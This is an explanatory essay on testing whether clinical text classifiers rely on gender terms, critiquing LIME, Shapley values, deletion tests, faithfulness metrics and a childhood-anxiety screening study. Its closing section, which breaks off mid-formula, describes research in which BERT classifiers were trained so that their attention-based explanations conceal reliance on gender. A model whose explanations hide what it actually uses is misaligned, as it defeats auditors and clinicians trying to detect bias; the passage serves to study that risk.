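The three words of the toy example can be added in six orders. "Emily" comes before "she" in three of them and raises the logit by 1 each time. In the other three, "she" has already raised it and "Emily" adds nothing. The score for "Emily" is the average, 0.5, and "she" gets the same score. "Worry" always adds 2. The scores add up to 3, the difference between the full note and an empty one, just as they did with integrated gradients. "Emily" and "she" score the same because of symmetry, the property that two words must receive the same score if they make the same difference to every set of other words.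 *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) lists symmetry among the defining properties of the Shapley value.

Shapley values cannot tell apart the two toy classifiers, even though deleting one word has opposite results in them.

| Method (logit scale) | Either "Emily" or "she" is enough | The classifier needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Single-word deletion | 0 each | 1 each |
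| LIME with default weights | 0.34 each | 0.66 each |
| Equally weighted linear fit | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| Shapley value | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| Group deletion | 1 for the pair | 1 for the pair |

A score of 0.5 for "Emily" would mislead a hospital that wanted to know whether removing names would stop the classifier from using gender. Removing names from this note has no effect in the first classifier and eliminates the whole gender effect in the second.

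Exact Shapley values are out of reach for real notes because the number of word sets doubles with each additional word. Thirty words already give more than a billion. SHAP methods estimate the values from a sample. Lundberg and Lee showed that a regression like LIME's yields Shapley values if a copy with k of the n words has the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. The weight is infinite for the full note and the empty one, which forces the fit to match both exactly. They call this method Kernel SHAP. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that these weights and LIME's divide non-linear effects quite differently, as the table illustrates for two gender terms.

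A researcher can avoid much of this trouble by treating all the gender terms as a single feature. In the toy note, that feature scores 1 in both classifiers under every method in the table. When an effect depends on both gender and a symptom, Shapley values still divide it between them. In the earlier classifier, where "she" matters only if the note mentions worry, "she" gets a Shapley value of 0.5, although deleting it lowers the logit by 1.

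The value v(S) also needs a definition, since a model cannot ignore the words outside S. Lundberg and Lee define it as the expected output given the words in S, then approximate it by assuming that words occur independently. Sarpong and Commey explain that filling in the absent words independently of the present ones gives the same Shapley values as the conditional definition only if the words are independent. Gender terms are strongly dependent on one another.

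Suppose that a classifier adds 1 to the logit for "she" and ignores names, and that half of the notes contain both "Emily" and "she" while the other half contain neither. Under the conditional definition, learning that a note contains "Emily" raises the expected logit by 0.5, because the note must also contain "she". "Emily" therefore gets a Shapley value of 0.25, although the classifier never uses it. A proxy such as "cheerleading" could get a nonzero value in the same way. An audit of which words a classifier relies on should change some words and keep the rest fixed, as deletion does and as SHAP's text software does by masking.

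### What to put in the gap

A note with missing words may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The classifier's output could then change because the text is damaged rather than because the gender terms are gone. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) therefore argues that edited inputs should stay close to the model's training data.

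The problem gets worse as more text is deleted. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) tested BERT classifiers on film reviews, pairs of sentences and reading-comprehension questions. Deleting one word reduced accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points. LIME's copies of the text, which lack half their words on average, reduced it by 16 to 26 points.

Group deletion is much closer to the mild end, since gender terms make up only a small share of a note. Many of the gaps also read normally in clinical writing. "She denies chest pain" becomes "denies chest pain", which many clinicians would write anyway. Other sentences change their meaning, as when "the nurse asked her to rest" becomes "the nurse asked to rest". A researcher can check for damage by deleting the same number of common words that don't reveal gender, such as "the" and "was". If the output changes as much as it did for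 the gender terms, the original result is weak evidence that the classifier relies on those terms.

Mask tokens preserve the note's length and mark where words are missing, but a classifier has usually not encountered them since its initial training. SHAP's documentation describes a text tool that uses the model's own mask token if there is one and three dots otherwise. The tool can also merge consecutive masked words into one mask, so a first and last name may leave one mask or two.

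Replacing gendered words with neutral ones, instead of deleting them, preserves the grammar. "The patient" is common in clinical notes and fits most places where "she" is the subject. "They" is riskier because it could refer to the child's parents or suggest a nonbinary patient. Any neutral word may itself affect the classifier, so trying more than one is worthwhile.

A language model can fill the gaps with plausible words. Input marginalization uses BERT to predict replacements for a missing word, then compares the classifier's original output with its average output over those replacements, weighted by BERT's probability for each. This produces natural text but works badly for pronouns. If the missing word is "she" and BERT gives it a probability of 98% based on the rest of the note, the original note makes up 98% of the average. If "she" adds 1 to the logit and any other word adds nothing,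 the average logit is only 0.02 below the original.

Pham and colleagues identified this flaw. BERT guessed the missing word correctly 49% to 65% of the time, depending on the dataset, and highly predictable words scored close to zero even after the team randomised the classifier's weights. In four kinds of test, they found no evidence that the method was better than plain deletion. Filling gaps slightly improved LIME in tests that removed the top-scoring words and retrained the classifier, presumably because LIME's copies have many more gaps, but it did not bring LIME's scores closer to the words people had marked as important.

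Masking all the gender terms before BERT fills any in would stop the model from copying one pronoun from another. But BERT might then infer the gender from "hysterectomy", or turn some copies of a girl's note into a boy's. The result would mix deletion with gender swapping and be hard to interpret.

### Long clinical notes

Because LIME removes words at random, two runs on the same note can give different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues considered their method fairly robust to this noise, but long medical documents are a harder test. In *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025) applied LIME to cancer pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens. With the default of 5,000 copies, the explanation of a single report changed from run to run. After repeating LIME on hundreds of reports, they concluded that stable results required a minimum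 of about 50,000 copies.

This is partly because they scored words by position, so a report could have as many as 3,000 coefficients to estimate from 5,000 copies. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's scores stabilize with enough copies, but the number required by their worst-case guarantee grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words. For a restaurant review with 35 distinct words, scores from 100 runs of 5,000 copies were close to the theoretical values. More copies do not remove every source of variation, though. In one of their examples, the score for the word "came" changed from negative to positive when they changed the width of the weighting function, and they know of no principled way to choose that width.

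Stable scores also took a long time to compute. Dhaubhadel and colleagues estimated that LIME would take about 80 hours for 1,000 reports, compared with 50 minutes for a version of gradient times input. They chose the gradient method and also rejected SHAP as too slow. Single-word deletion and group deletion involve no randomness. Fixing LIME's random seed makes its result repeatable, but only by reproducing the same sampling error. It is more informative to repeat the analysis with several seeds and compare the total score of the gender terms.

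In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2026) applied LIME to a transformer that predicts whether a patient with kidney stones will have a long hospital stay. They used 467 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. In one experiment, they made 500 copies of an invented note about a 65-year-old woman with chest pain, with words deleted from the copies. The model gave 17.2% of them a probability above 0.75 for a long stay. One copy that scored 0.778 was missing more than half of its words, including "female" and "She". This does not show that gender was irrelevant to the prediction, because so many other words were missing too. The high score is not necessarily a mistake either, since the copy still mentioned diabetes and chronic disease. But LIME's explanations are based on thousands of such outputs, and nobody knows what the right output would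 be for most of them.

The team also collected the ten highest-scoring tokens from each of 20 summaries. Underscores, numbers and words such as "no", "and" and "Your" were common. Clinical terms such as "pain" and "ureteral" dominated only after the team filtered out stopwords, which are very frequent words that carry little meaning on their own. This filter would be a serious mistake in an audit of gender, because standard stopword lists include "he", "she" and "her".

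When they removed the top ten tokens one by one, the first one or two removals usually caused a sharp drop in the predicted probability, and those after the third or fourth made little difference. The test provides little evidence about the effect of removing all the gender terms, though it might make a pronoun ranked eighth look negligible. Miok and colleagues also list instability among LIME's problems, but they never repeat LIME on the same note in their experiments. *TT-XAI* (2025) describes LIME and SHAP as less reliable on long text because deletions break the grammar, but it cites earlier work for this. The repeated runs on pathology reports are more direct evidence of instability, although Dhaubhadel and colleagues give no figure for how much the scores varied.

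Deleting words causes a further problem when the software cuts long notes to a maximum length. Miok and colleagues kept 1,024 tokens of each summary, about as many as Ive and colleagues kept of each child's notes. If the explanation software deletes words before the classifier's software shortens the note, every deletion pulls in text from beyond the cut-off. A LIME copy missing half its words would include text from about twice as far into the record. Even group deletion could replace 30 pronouns with a new sentence about a panic attack, and the auditor would mistake the effect of that sentence for an effect of gender. Shortening the note before deleting anything prevents this, and so does replacing each removed token with another single token.

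## A case study in detecting anxiety from children's records

Ive and colleagues' study of childhood anxiety shows how error rates, LIME scores and retraining fit together as evidence, because they used all three on the same group of classifiers. They posted a preprint at the end of December 2024, and *Communications Medicine* published the study on March 5, 2026. The study's figures below come from the preprint. Cincinnati Children's announcement of the published version, *International Team Advances Fairer, More Accurate AI for Children with Anxiety* (2026), gives two of the same main results: the difference in length between boys' and girls' notes, and a reduction in bias of up to 27% after changes to the training notes.

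### Five classifiers for five ages

The hospital's database holds 63 million notes on more than 1.3 million patients. The team counted a child as an anxiety case if the record contained any of 32 diagnostic codes, which range from panic disorder to adjustment disorder with anxiety. They built separate datasets for children first diagnosed at age 5, 8, 10, 12 or 15. They matched each case with one control, a child of the same sex born within 30 days who had no anxiety diagnosis by the same date. The five training sets contained 20,454 children, half of them controls. The hospital's announcement reports nearly 20,000 anxiety cases, a figure that probably includes the controls.

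The classifiers had to detect anxiety before a clinician diagnosed it, so the team used only notes from before the first diagnosis. They kept progress notes and telephone encounters, removed near-duplicates and joined each child's 25 most recent notes. They fine-tuned Clinical-BigBird, a transformer already trained on clinical text, separately for each age group and tested each version on roughly 850 to 1,280 children. Accuracy averaged 0.61, where guessing would give 0.50. About 27% of the predicted probabilities were between 0.4 and 0.6, close enough to the cut-off of 0.5 for a small effect to change the predicted class.

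### The girls whom the classifiers missed

The false negative rate, the share of anxious children whom a classifier labels as controls, was higher for girls at every age. The 9-percentage-point gap mentioned earlier is the average.

| Age at diagnosis | Anxious boys missed | Anxious girls missed | Gap (percentage points) | Extra words in boys' notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 37% | 13 | 696 |
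| 8 | 58% | 62% | 4 | 755 |
| 10 | 28% | 36% | 8 | 732 |
| 12 | 28% | 36% | 8 | 505 |
| 15 | 42% | 55% | 13 | 27 |

According to Cincinnati Children's, the gap was most pronounced in adolescence. In the preprint, it was just as large among the 5-year-olds.

Results on other measures are more mixed. Half of the 12-year-olds of each sex were cases, but the error rates imply that the classifier labelled about 60% of the boys and 50% of the girls as cases. It missed anxious girls more often than anxious boys, but it raised fewer false alarms about girls and was slightly more accurate for them (0.64 against 0.62). The team also averaged the false positive and false negative rates for each sex and divided the girls' average by the boys'. This ratio exceeded 1.25, the team's threshold for significant bias, only for the 10-year-olds' classifier.

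Ive and colleagues think that the gap probably comes from differences in how much information the notes contain and how clinicians word them. Length alone doesn't explain the gap well. The 15-year-olds had one of the two largest gaps, although boys' notes were only 27 words longer at that age. The 8-year-olds had the smallest gap but the largest difference in length. The 1,000-token limit also removed nearly all of the extra text, apparently leaving an average input of about 732 words for boys and 725 for girls.

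Unequal numbers of boys and girls also weaken the evidence on wording. The team measured the overlap between the vocabularies of boys' and girls' notes as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in both. The overlap was lowest at ages 5 and 15, where the gap was largest. But these ages also have the most unequal numbers of boys and girls, and a smaller group will usually produce fewer distinct words, which lowers the overlap. Across all five ages, the overlap falls steadily as the numbers become more unequal, from 0.74 at age 12 (45% boys) to 0.42 at age 15 (31% boys). Comparing equal numbers of boys and girls would show how much of the pattern comes from wording.

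Another possible cause is that boys and girls attended different clinics. At age 5, girls' notes came mostly from general, developmental and behavioural paediatrics, while boys' notes often came from departments such as neurology and gastroenterology.

### What the LIME tally counted

To check whether the classifiers relied on gender terms, the team selected the ten most confident case predictions and the ten most confident control predictions at each age, 100 in all. They used LIME to find the five most influential words for each prediction and pooled these into one vocabulary for cases and one for controls. Names and gendered pronouns made up 10% of the case vocabulary and 4% of the control vocabulary. The team concluded that the classifiers relied mostly on relevant words, with some tendency to use gender terms.

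The 10% is a share of distinct words, which makes gender terms look more common than they were. "Anxiety" counts once even if it was influential for 30 children, while 30 different names count as 30 words. According to the preprint, the gender terms in the case vocabulary appeared an average of once each. Since every word in the vocabulary appears at least once, each of these terms, including "she", was apparently among the top five for only one child. The top-five lists for the 50 case predictions had 250 places in total. If the vocabulary contained 150 distinct words, for example, the 15 gender terms would have filled 15 of those places, or 6%.

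The tally also needs a baseline. Names and pronouns are common in notes, so some would appear even among five words drawn at random from each note. Repeating the calculation with random words would show whether 10% is high.

The high score for "she" calls for caution, because "of" was also among the ten case words with the highest average scores, and "and" and "to" were among the ten most frequent. The meaning of "of" is unrelated to anxiety, so these scores may be noise, or they may reflect the type of note. Frequent words for controls included "eye", "glasses" and "hearing", which suggest routine examinations, while those for cases included "mood" and "coping". A clinician who describes a child's week in full sentences will use many more pronouns than one who records the results of an eye test. "She" could then indicate a narrative note about behaviour, as "he" would in a boy's record.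 Ive and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, and their tally cannot rule it out because it combines boys and girls.

### How gender terms could help in matched data

Matching by sex limits what a classifier can learn from gender. Half of the girls and half of the boys in each training set were cases, so knowing only that a child is a girl does not help predict the label. Ive and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their design.

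Gender can still matter in combination with other information. Cologne and Langholz (2007) explain in *Selecting Controls for Assessing Interaction in Nested Case-control Studies* that researchers who match on a factor can't estimate its own effect from the sample, but can still estimate how it changes the effects of other factors. Suppose that "worry" appears in the notes of 40 out of 50 anxious girls and 10 out of 50 other girls, but in the notes of half of both the anxious boys and the other boys. A girl whose notes mention worry has an 80% chance of being a case, and a girl whose notes don't has a 20% chance. For boys, the chance is 50% either way. A classifier could estimate these probabilities more accurately by using "she", which would raise the predicted probability for girls whose notes mention worry and lower it for the other girls.

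A classifier trained on unmatched records could learn to predict a higher risk for a teenager from the word "she" alone, because girls made up 36% of the cases at age 5 but 69% at age 15. The results from the matched data therefore don't show how strongly a screening tool trained on all the hospital's patients would rely on gender.

Names could predict the label for reasons unrelated to the child's gender. One reason is race, which the team did not match. Cases made up 51% to 53% of the White children and 41% to 47% of the others, and names partly reveal race. Many of the names in a record also belong to people other than the patient. In *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*, Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues (2008) found that 2,434 nursing notes from intensive care named clinicians 518 times, relatives or patients' representatives 125 times and patients only 34 times.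 Notes about children's mental health may name the patient more often, but the software that Ive and colleagues used finds names without working out whose they are.

If one therapist treats many anxious children, that therapist's surname will help predict anxiety, and the tally will include it as a gender term. A list of the patients, relatives and staff in each record would let the team tell whose name it is.

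### From word scores to a whole classifier

LIME explains one prediction at a time, so claims about a classifier depend on which predictions the researcher selects. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that a single explanation is not enough to judge a model and recommended a varied, representative set. Their procedure calculates a word's overall importance as the square root of the sum of its absolute scores across all notes. If "she" scores 0.05 in each of 100 notes, its importance is √5, or about 2.24. A name that scores 0.5 in one note and is absent from the others has an importance of only 0.71, yet a tally of top-five words could include the name and miss "she". The procedure then selects notes that together contain as many of the important words as possible.

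Ive and colleagues chose the most confident predictions because they considered them the most useful. These predictions are reasonable for checking whether a classifier has learned sensible medical vocabulary, but poor for studying the missed girls. None of these girls can be among the 50 case predictions, because the classifier labelled them as controls. Some may be among the 50 control predictions, but the preprint does not report how many. The selection also excludes every prediction near the cut-off, where a weak effect of "she" would be most likely to change the outcome. Uncertain predictions were 5 percentage points more common for girls than for boys.

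Evidence from outside medicine is mixed on how much a better sample would help. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten misleading features to product reviews and trained pairs of classifiers that performed equally well on validation data but differed by at least 5 percentage points on test data. Simulated users who saw LIME explanations for a well-chosen set of reviews could usually pick the better classifier. These users recognised every misleading feature as soon as it appeared in an explanation, which is much easier than deciding whether "she" refers to a patient or her mother.

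Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested a question closer to the anxiety study's. They calculated scores for words about race, gender and religion in hate speech classifiers, using 16 variants of common methods, though not LIME. Within a single classifier, the better methods identified predictions that changed when the researchers replaced one group's words with another's. But the average scores were not a reliable way to find which of several classifiers was least sensitive to such replacements, and making the replacements in a validation set worked better.

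Wang and colleagues found that the scores were even less useful for predicting differences in error rates between groups, where they ranked the classifiers no better than chance. Ranking the classifiers by gaps measured directly on validation data worked no better, which suggests that these gaps are unstable. A high score for "she" can therefore be a good reason to examine a particular prediction, but it is weak evidence about how many girls a classifier will miss.

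### Changing the training notes

The team changed the training notes in two ways and retrained the classifiers after each change. The first change removed the 20% of sentences with the least information, as measured by TF-IDF, a score that is high for words frequent in one document but rare in others. The second replaced names with labels such as "person1" and pronouns with neutral ones such as "they". For comparison, the team also removed 20% of sentences at random. They tested all the retrained classifiers on unmodified test notes.

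Removing low-information sentences reduced the average gap in false negative rates by 0.024, or 27%. Neutralising names and pronouns alone widened the gap by 0.008, and making both changes reduced it by 0.022. The preprint therefore shows the 27% reduction coming from sentence removal alone, although Cincinnati Children's attributes it to both changes.

| Age | Original notes | Random sentences removed | Low-information sentences removed | Names and pronouns neutralised | Low-information sentences removed and terms neutralised |
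|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 14 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 12 | 10 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 12 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 14 | 8 |
| 15 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 8 |

The gap sometimes shrank mainly because the classifier missed more anxious boys. Removing low-information sentences cut the gap among 5-year-olds from 13 points to 2, as the share of anxious boys missed rose from 24% to 34% while the share of anxious girls missed barely changed, from 37% to 36%. With both changes, the classifier missed 51% of anxious girls and 47% of anxious boys in this age group, so it did worse for both sexes even though the gap shrank. Among 15-year-olds, removing sentences reduced the share of anxious girls missed from 55% to 43%, but false alarms rose from 24% to 35% for girls and from 26% to 44% for boys.

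These changes are also small compared with the likely noise. A typical test set in the study, with 200 anxious girls and 300 anxious boys, gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points for the gap at one age. The average gap of 0.09 across five ages is too large to dismiss as sampling error, but a change of 0.008 could easily be chance. The margin does not apply directly to comparisons between classifiers tested on the same children, where randomness in training matters more.

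Ive and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the improvement from sentence removal and the slight harm from neutralisation may both be due to chance. In *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers*, Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) trained classifiers on MIMIC-III records with different random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in training. They found that performance for demographic groups varied substantially between seeds that gave similar overall performance. In *Your fairness may vary* (2021), a study of toxic language classifiers, changing the seed moved one model's measure of unequal treatment between 0.11 and 0.30, while its balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six training runs of a speech recognition model. For the group with the most errors, results varied 2.7 times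 as widely between runs as the margin of error from a single run would suggest.

The team also repeated the LIME tally after removing low-information sentences. Gender terms fell from 10% to 3% of the case vocabulary, which they present as a benefit, but the average number of appearances per gender term rose from 1 to 4.5. Gender terms therefore filled about 13.5 top-five places per 100 distinct words in the vocabulary, up from about 10. Unless the vocabulary shrank by more than a quarter, they appeared in the explanations more often than before. The preprint gives no tally for the classifiers trained only on neutralised notes, which would have been the most direct comparison.

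After retraining on neutralised notes, the classifiers missed an average of 54% of anxious girls, up from 45%, and 43% of anxious boys, up from 36%. This result is harder to interpret because the classifiers were tested on unmodified notes. They had learned the anxiety task from notes with "they" and "person1", then had to classify notes with "she" and "Emily". They could still respond to those words because Clinical-BigBird had learned about them in its earlier training. The unfamiliar style could also have affected their predictions, and neutralisation had removed clinicians' names as well as children's. This way of retraining did not help girls, but the result does not show how many girls the original classifiers missed because of gender terms.

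### Gender terms and the gap

Even if the classifiers relied on "she", as the tally suggests, this may not explain why they missed more girls than boys. The preprint does not report whether "she" raised or lowered the predicted probability of anxiety. In the tally, confident case predictions had more gender terms than confident control predictions, and the most influential words in a case prediction usually raise that probability. If "she" raised it, the word would have helped the classifiers detect anxious girls, as it does in the toy classifier, and removing its influence could widen the gap between girls and boys.

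On average, the original classifiers missed 45 of every 100 anxious girls and 36 of every 100 anxious boys. Gender terms would contribute to this gap only if they lowered the predicted probability below 0.5 for some anxious girls when boys with the same symptoms would have stayed above it. If gender terms in the test notes accounted for the whole gap, rewriting the girls' notes as boys' notes, with the same symptoms and history, would reduce the number missed from 45 to about 36.

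## Testing whether attribution scores match what a model uses

Ive and colleagues judged their anxiety classifiers partly by whether the words LIME picked out made clinical sense. That check measures plausibility, which is whether an explanation looks right to a person. A plausible explanation may still not be faithful, meaning that it may not match what the classifier computes. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work arguing that researchers who study language models often confuse the two.

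Confusing a plausible explanation with an accurate one is especially risky in an audit of gender. Suppose LIME ranks "worry" first and "she" second for a girl's note. A clinician might dismiss "she" as an error because a pronoun is not a symptom, even though the classifier uses it. An explanation that omits "she" looks better, even if the classifier uses the word. Some benchmarks compare explanations with words that people marked as evidence, which measures plausibility because people mark the words they think should matter.

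### Deleting the highest-scoring words

Two common tests of faithfulness rerun the classifier on part of the note. Let p(x) be the predicted probability for note x, and let r be the k words with the highest attribution scores. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone).

If the highest-scoring words are the ones the model relies on, deleting them should lower the predicted probability a lot, and keeping only them should lower it very little. The first drop is called comprehensiveness and the second sufficiency, so a good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Researchers usually average each measure over several values of k, which sets how many of the top words are deleted or kept.

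The toy classifier from the earlier sections, which treats either "Emily" or "she" as enough to indicate a girl, gives these results for the note "Emily feels constant worry and she sleeps badly":

| Two highest-scoring words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "worry" and "Emily" | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| "worry" and "sleeps" | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| "Emily" and "she" | 0.23 | 0.46 |

Comprehensiveness does not distinguish an explanation that includes "Emily" from one that includes "sleeps", a word the classifier ignores, because "she" stays in the note in both cases. Sufficiency does, but it requires running the classifier on two isolated words, an input unlike a real note.

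Neither number is comparable between classifiers. In the toy note, deleting every word lowers the probability by 0.61, so no explanation can have a higher comprehensiveness. If another classifier's probability never falls by more than 0.10, even a perfect explanation of it scores at most 0.10. An auditor could correct for this by dividing each score by the highest score that any k words from the same note would achieve. A clinical note has far too many sets of k words to try them all, so the auditor would have to estimate that maximum.

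Infidelity tests the sizes of the scores as well as their order. It measures how well the scores predict the effect of an edit:

infidelity = E_I [(Σ_i I_i φ_i − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

Here, I is a random edit, φ_i is the score of word i, and f is the classifier's output. For deletions, I_i is 1 if the edit removes word i and 0 otherwise. The first sum is the drop in output that the scores predict, and the rest is the actual drop.

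The choice of edits can decide which method scores better. Suppose a test deletes "worry", "Emily" or "she" at random, one at a time. Deleting "worry" lowers the logit by 2, and deleting either gender term lowers it by 0. Single-word deletion uses these drops as its scores, so its infidelity is 0. Integrated gradients with an empty reference gives scores of 2, 0.5 and 0.5, for an infidelity of 0.17. If the test instead always deletes both gender terms together, the logit falls by 1. The integrated gradients scores for the two terms add up to 1, so its infidelity is 0. The single-word deletion scores add up to 0, so its infidelity is 1.

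Tests based on deletion therefore tend to favour methods based on the same kind of deletion. Sarpong and Commey show that, for any fixed distribution of edits, the scores with the lowest infidelity are the solution to a least-squares regression on those edits. LIME fits a very similar regression. If a test deletes words the way LIME does, LIME has an advantage that has little to do with how well it describes the classifier's behaviour on real notes. LIME may also give a word a high score because removing the word breaks a sentence, and then do well on comprehensiveness because of the same broken sentence.

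One test of attribution scores is to delete the top-scoring words from all the training texts, train a new classifier, and compare its accuracy with that of a classifier trained after random deletions. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, though it takes a lot of computation. It works poorly for gender terms, because a classifier trained without "she" may learn to use "daughter" or "hysterectomy" instead, and its accuracy will barely fall even if the original classifier relied heavily on "she".

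The tests also give conflicting results. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which several popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly with one another, and the attribution method that ranked highest on one metric often ranked lowest on another. For text, they recommend the approach of Bastings and colleagues, who planted artificial shortcuts in the training data, confirmed that the classifier used them, and then checked whether each attribution method ranked the shortcuts near the top.

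### Sentences with a known answer

Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used gender words in *GECOBench* to build a test in which the correct explanation is known. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books and wrote a female, a male and a non-binary version of each. For example, the male version of "She touches the heart of her Aunt" replaces "She", "her" and "Aunt" with "He", "his" and "Uncle". The classifier is given a sentence and has to identify which version it is. Words such as "heart" appear equally often in all three versions, so they cannot help, and a correct explanation should highlight only the altered words.

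In a harder set, the team changed only the words that refer to the grammatical subject, so "Aunt" stays the same in every version. A child's record poses a similar difficulty, because a classifier would have to tell the girl's pronouns from her mother's.

To score an explanation, the team converted its attribution scores into shares that add up to 1, and then added up the shares of the altered words. They call the result mass accuracy:

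MA = Σ_j s_j h_j,

where s_j is the share of word j and h_j is 1 if the team altered it and 0 otherwise. If "She" gets 0.5, "her" gets 0.2 and the other words share the remaining 0.3, the mass accuracy is 0.7. An explanation that highlights only "She" can still score 1. This is sensible, because a classifier may need only one of several gender words.

The team trained different parts of BERT on these sentences and compared the resulting versions. They also trained a much smaller model, with a single attention layer, from scratch.

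| Model | Parts trained on these sentences | Accuracy, all gender words altered | Accuracy, only the subject's words altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | none | 65.2% | 56.6% |
| BERT | final layer | 98.7% | 90.2% |
| BERT | final layer and new embeddings | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| BERT | final layer and existing embeddings | 99.8% | 97.4% |
| BERT | final layer, existing embeddings and attention layers | 99.7% | 98.8% |
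| One-layer model | everything | 99.5% | 85.1% |

The test covered eight attribution methods, including plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LIME and two versions of SHAP. There were two baselines. One assigned random scores, and the other scored each word by its covariance with the label, without using the model. The covariance baseline works very well here because the altered words determine the label almost directly.

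Integrated gradients did best for every version of BERT, and LIME and Gradient SHAP, which combines gradients with Shapley values, were also among the best. But no method matched the covariance baseline. When only the subject's words varied, most methods had a mass accuracy below 0.25, so more than three quarters of the attribution went to words that do not reveal the answer. Mass accuracy was often above 0.25 when all gender words varied, partly because even random attribution scores do better when a sentence contains more altered words.

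Pretraining seemed to make explanations worse. Compared with BERT, almost all the methods scored higher on the one-layer model, where gradient times input nearly equalled the covariance baseline. Training BERT's embeddings helped more than training only its final layer. Wilming and colleagues conclude that BERT's embeddings contain gender associations from pretraining, which affect the explanations. However, the one-layer model is also far simpler than BERT, which weakens the comparison between them as evidence for this. The BERT versions also differed in accuracy on the harder set, where those with any training ranged from 90% to 99%.

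A low mass accuracy can come from a biased model or a poor explanation, and the test cannot distinguish between them. If BERT associates "kitchen" with women and uses the word in its calculation, a faithful explanation will highlight "kitchen" and score lower. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that they measure whether explanations match the data, and they treat low scores partly as a sign of bias in the model.

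The answer key may also be wrong to treat verbs as unimportant. The non-binary versions use "they", which changes "touches" to "touch", so the verb ending helps to identify the version. But a sample entry in the paper marks the verb "loves" as unimportant. If the other entries treat verbs the same way, an explanation gets a lower score for correctly showing that the model uses verb endings.

The classifiers in GECOBench had to use gender words, which were the only reliable clues in sentences of at most about 30 tokens, yet most of the attribution often went to other tokens. In a clinical audit, an anxiety classifier that reads a thousand tokens may rely on "she" only slightly, so the scores of irrelevant words could easily hide the effect.

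### Explanations that work better for one gender

An attribution method may also be more accurate for one group of patients than another. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a diagnostic system that makes the same mistake for a man and a woman with identical symptoms. The explanation exposes the error in the woman's case but highlights convincing symptoms in the man's, so the doctor corrects only her diagnosis.

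The team tested six methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients, versions of both that multiply the scores by the input, LIME and SHAP. The five language models were BERT, TinyBERT, RoBERTa-large, GPT-2 and FairBERTa, whose developers trained it on text with altered gender words to reduce bias. The team used only the male and female versions of both sets of GECOBench sentences. They also used sentence pairs about gender stereotypes that they generated with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and short descriptions of criminal defendants from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending.

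Seven metrics measured the quality of each explanation. Four measured faithfulness: comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a "soft" version of each. The soft versions randomly set some of the numbers in each word's embedding to zero, with a probability that depends on the word's score, instead of deleting whole words. The other three metrics measured how concentrated the scores were on a few words and how much the scores changed after a small change to the input.

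The team compared the results for male and female texts in 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, metric and training run. The difference was statistically significant in 72.4% of them, where chance would produce about 5%. In 54.8%, it was also at least 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect by the usual convention. The share that met both criteria varied by method, from 49% for integrated gradients to 60% for its multiplied version, with SHAP at 59% and LIME at 57%. Neither gender had better explanations on every metric.

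The team trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on GECOBench sentences alone to test whether biased pretraining caused the disparity. More than 80% of the comparisons still showed a significant difference. They conclude that the attribution methods themselves contribute to the disparity.

But gender is also the label in GECOBench, and explanations can differ between any two classes. For example, a classifier could look only for male words and call every other sentence female, giving "male" a probability of 0.88 if "he" is present and 0.12 if it is not. Deleting "he" from a male sentence then lowers the probability of the correct class by 0.76, which is the comprehensiveness. Deleting "she" from a female sentence changes nothing, so the comprehensiveness is 0. The metric would show a large gap even though the classifier is perfectly accurate for both genders and an explanation could describe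 it faithfully in both cases. Dhaini and colleagues also found that the direction of the faithfulness gap usually depended more on the model than on the method, which fits this account. Repeating the experiment with sentences that differ only in "cat" and "dog" would show how much of the gap is specific to gender.

The COMPAS results are closer to clinical prediction because gender is only one of several facts about each person. With ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency, 63% of comparisons were significant, compared with fewer than 40% with the soft versions. The male and female defendants also differ in other ways, such as their number of previous offences, so the gap may not come from gender. Dhaini and colleagues suggest that larger models may reduce disparities, since RoBERTa-large often had the fewest. However, RoBERTa-large seems to have given every COMPAS defendant the same prediction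 (its true positive rate was 0 and its true negative rate was 1), so small differences between its explanations there are not reassuring.

The study gives auditors a reason to check whether LIME works worse for girls' notes than for boys', though it does not establish this. If an attribution method misses reliance on gender terms more often in girls' notes, an average over all patients will understate how much those terms affect girls.

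### Classifiers trained to hide their use of gender

Around 2020, several teams showed that developers could make a classifier rely on gender while its explanations suggested that it didn't. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) studied attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each token contributes when a layer combines information from across the text. Many researchers had used these weights to judge which words mattered.

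The team trained classifiers to tell surgeons from other physicians using short biographies. More than 80% of the surgeons were men, and the team discarded nine tenths of the female surgeons and male physicians to strengthen the link with gender. BERT was 97.2% accurate with gender words and 95.0% accurate without them. The team then added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = −λ log(1 − A),

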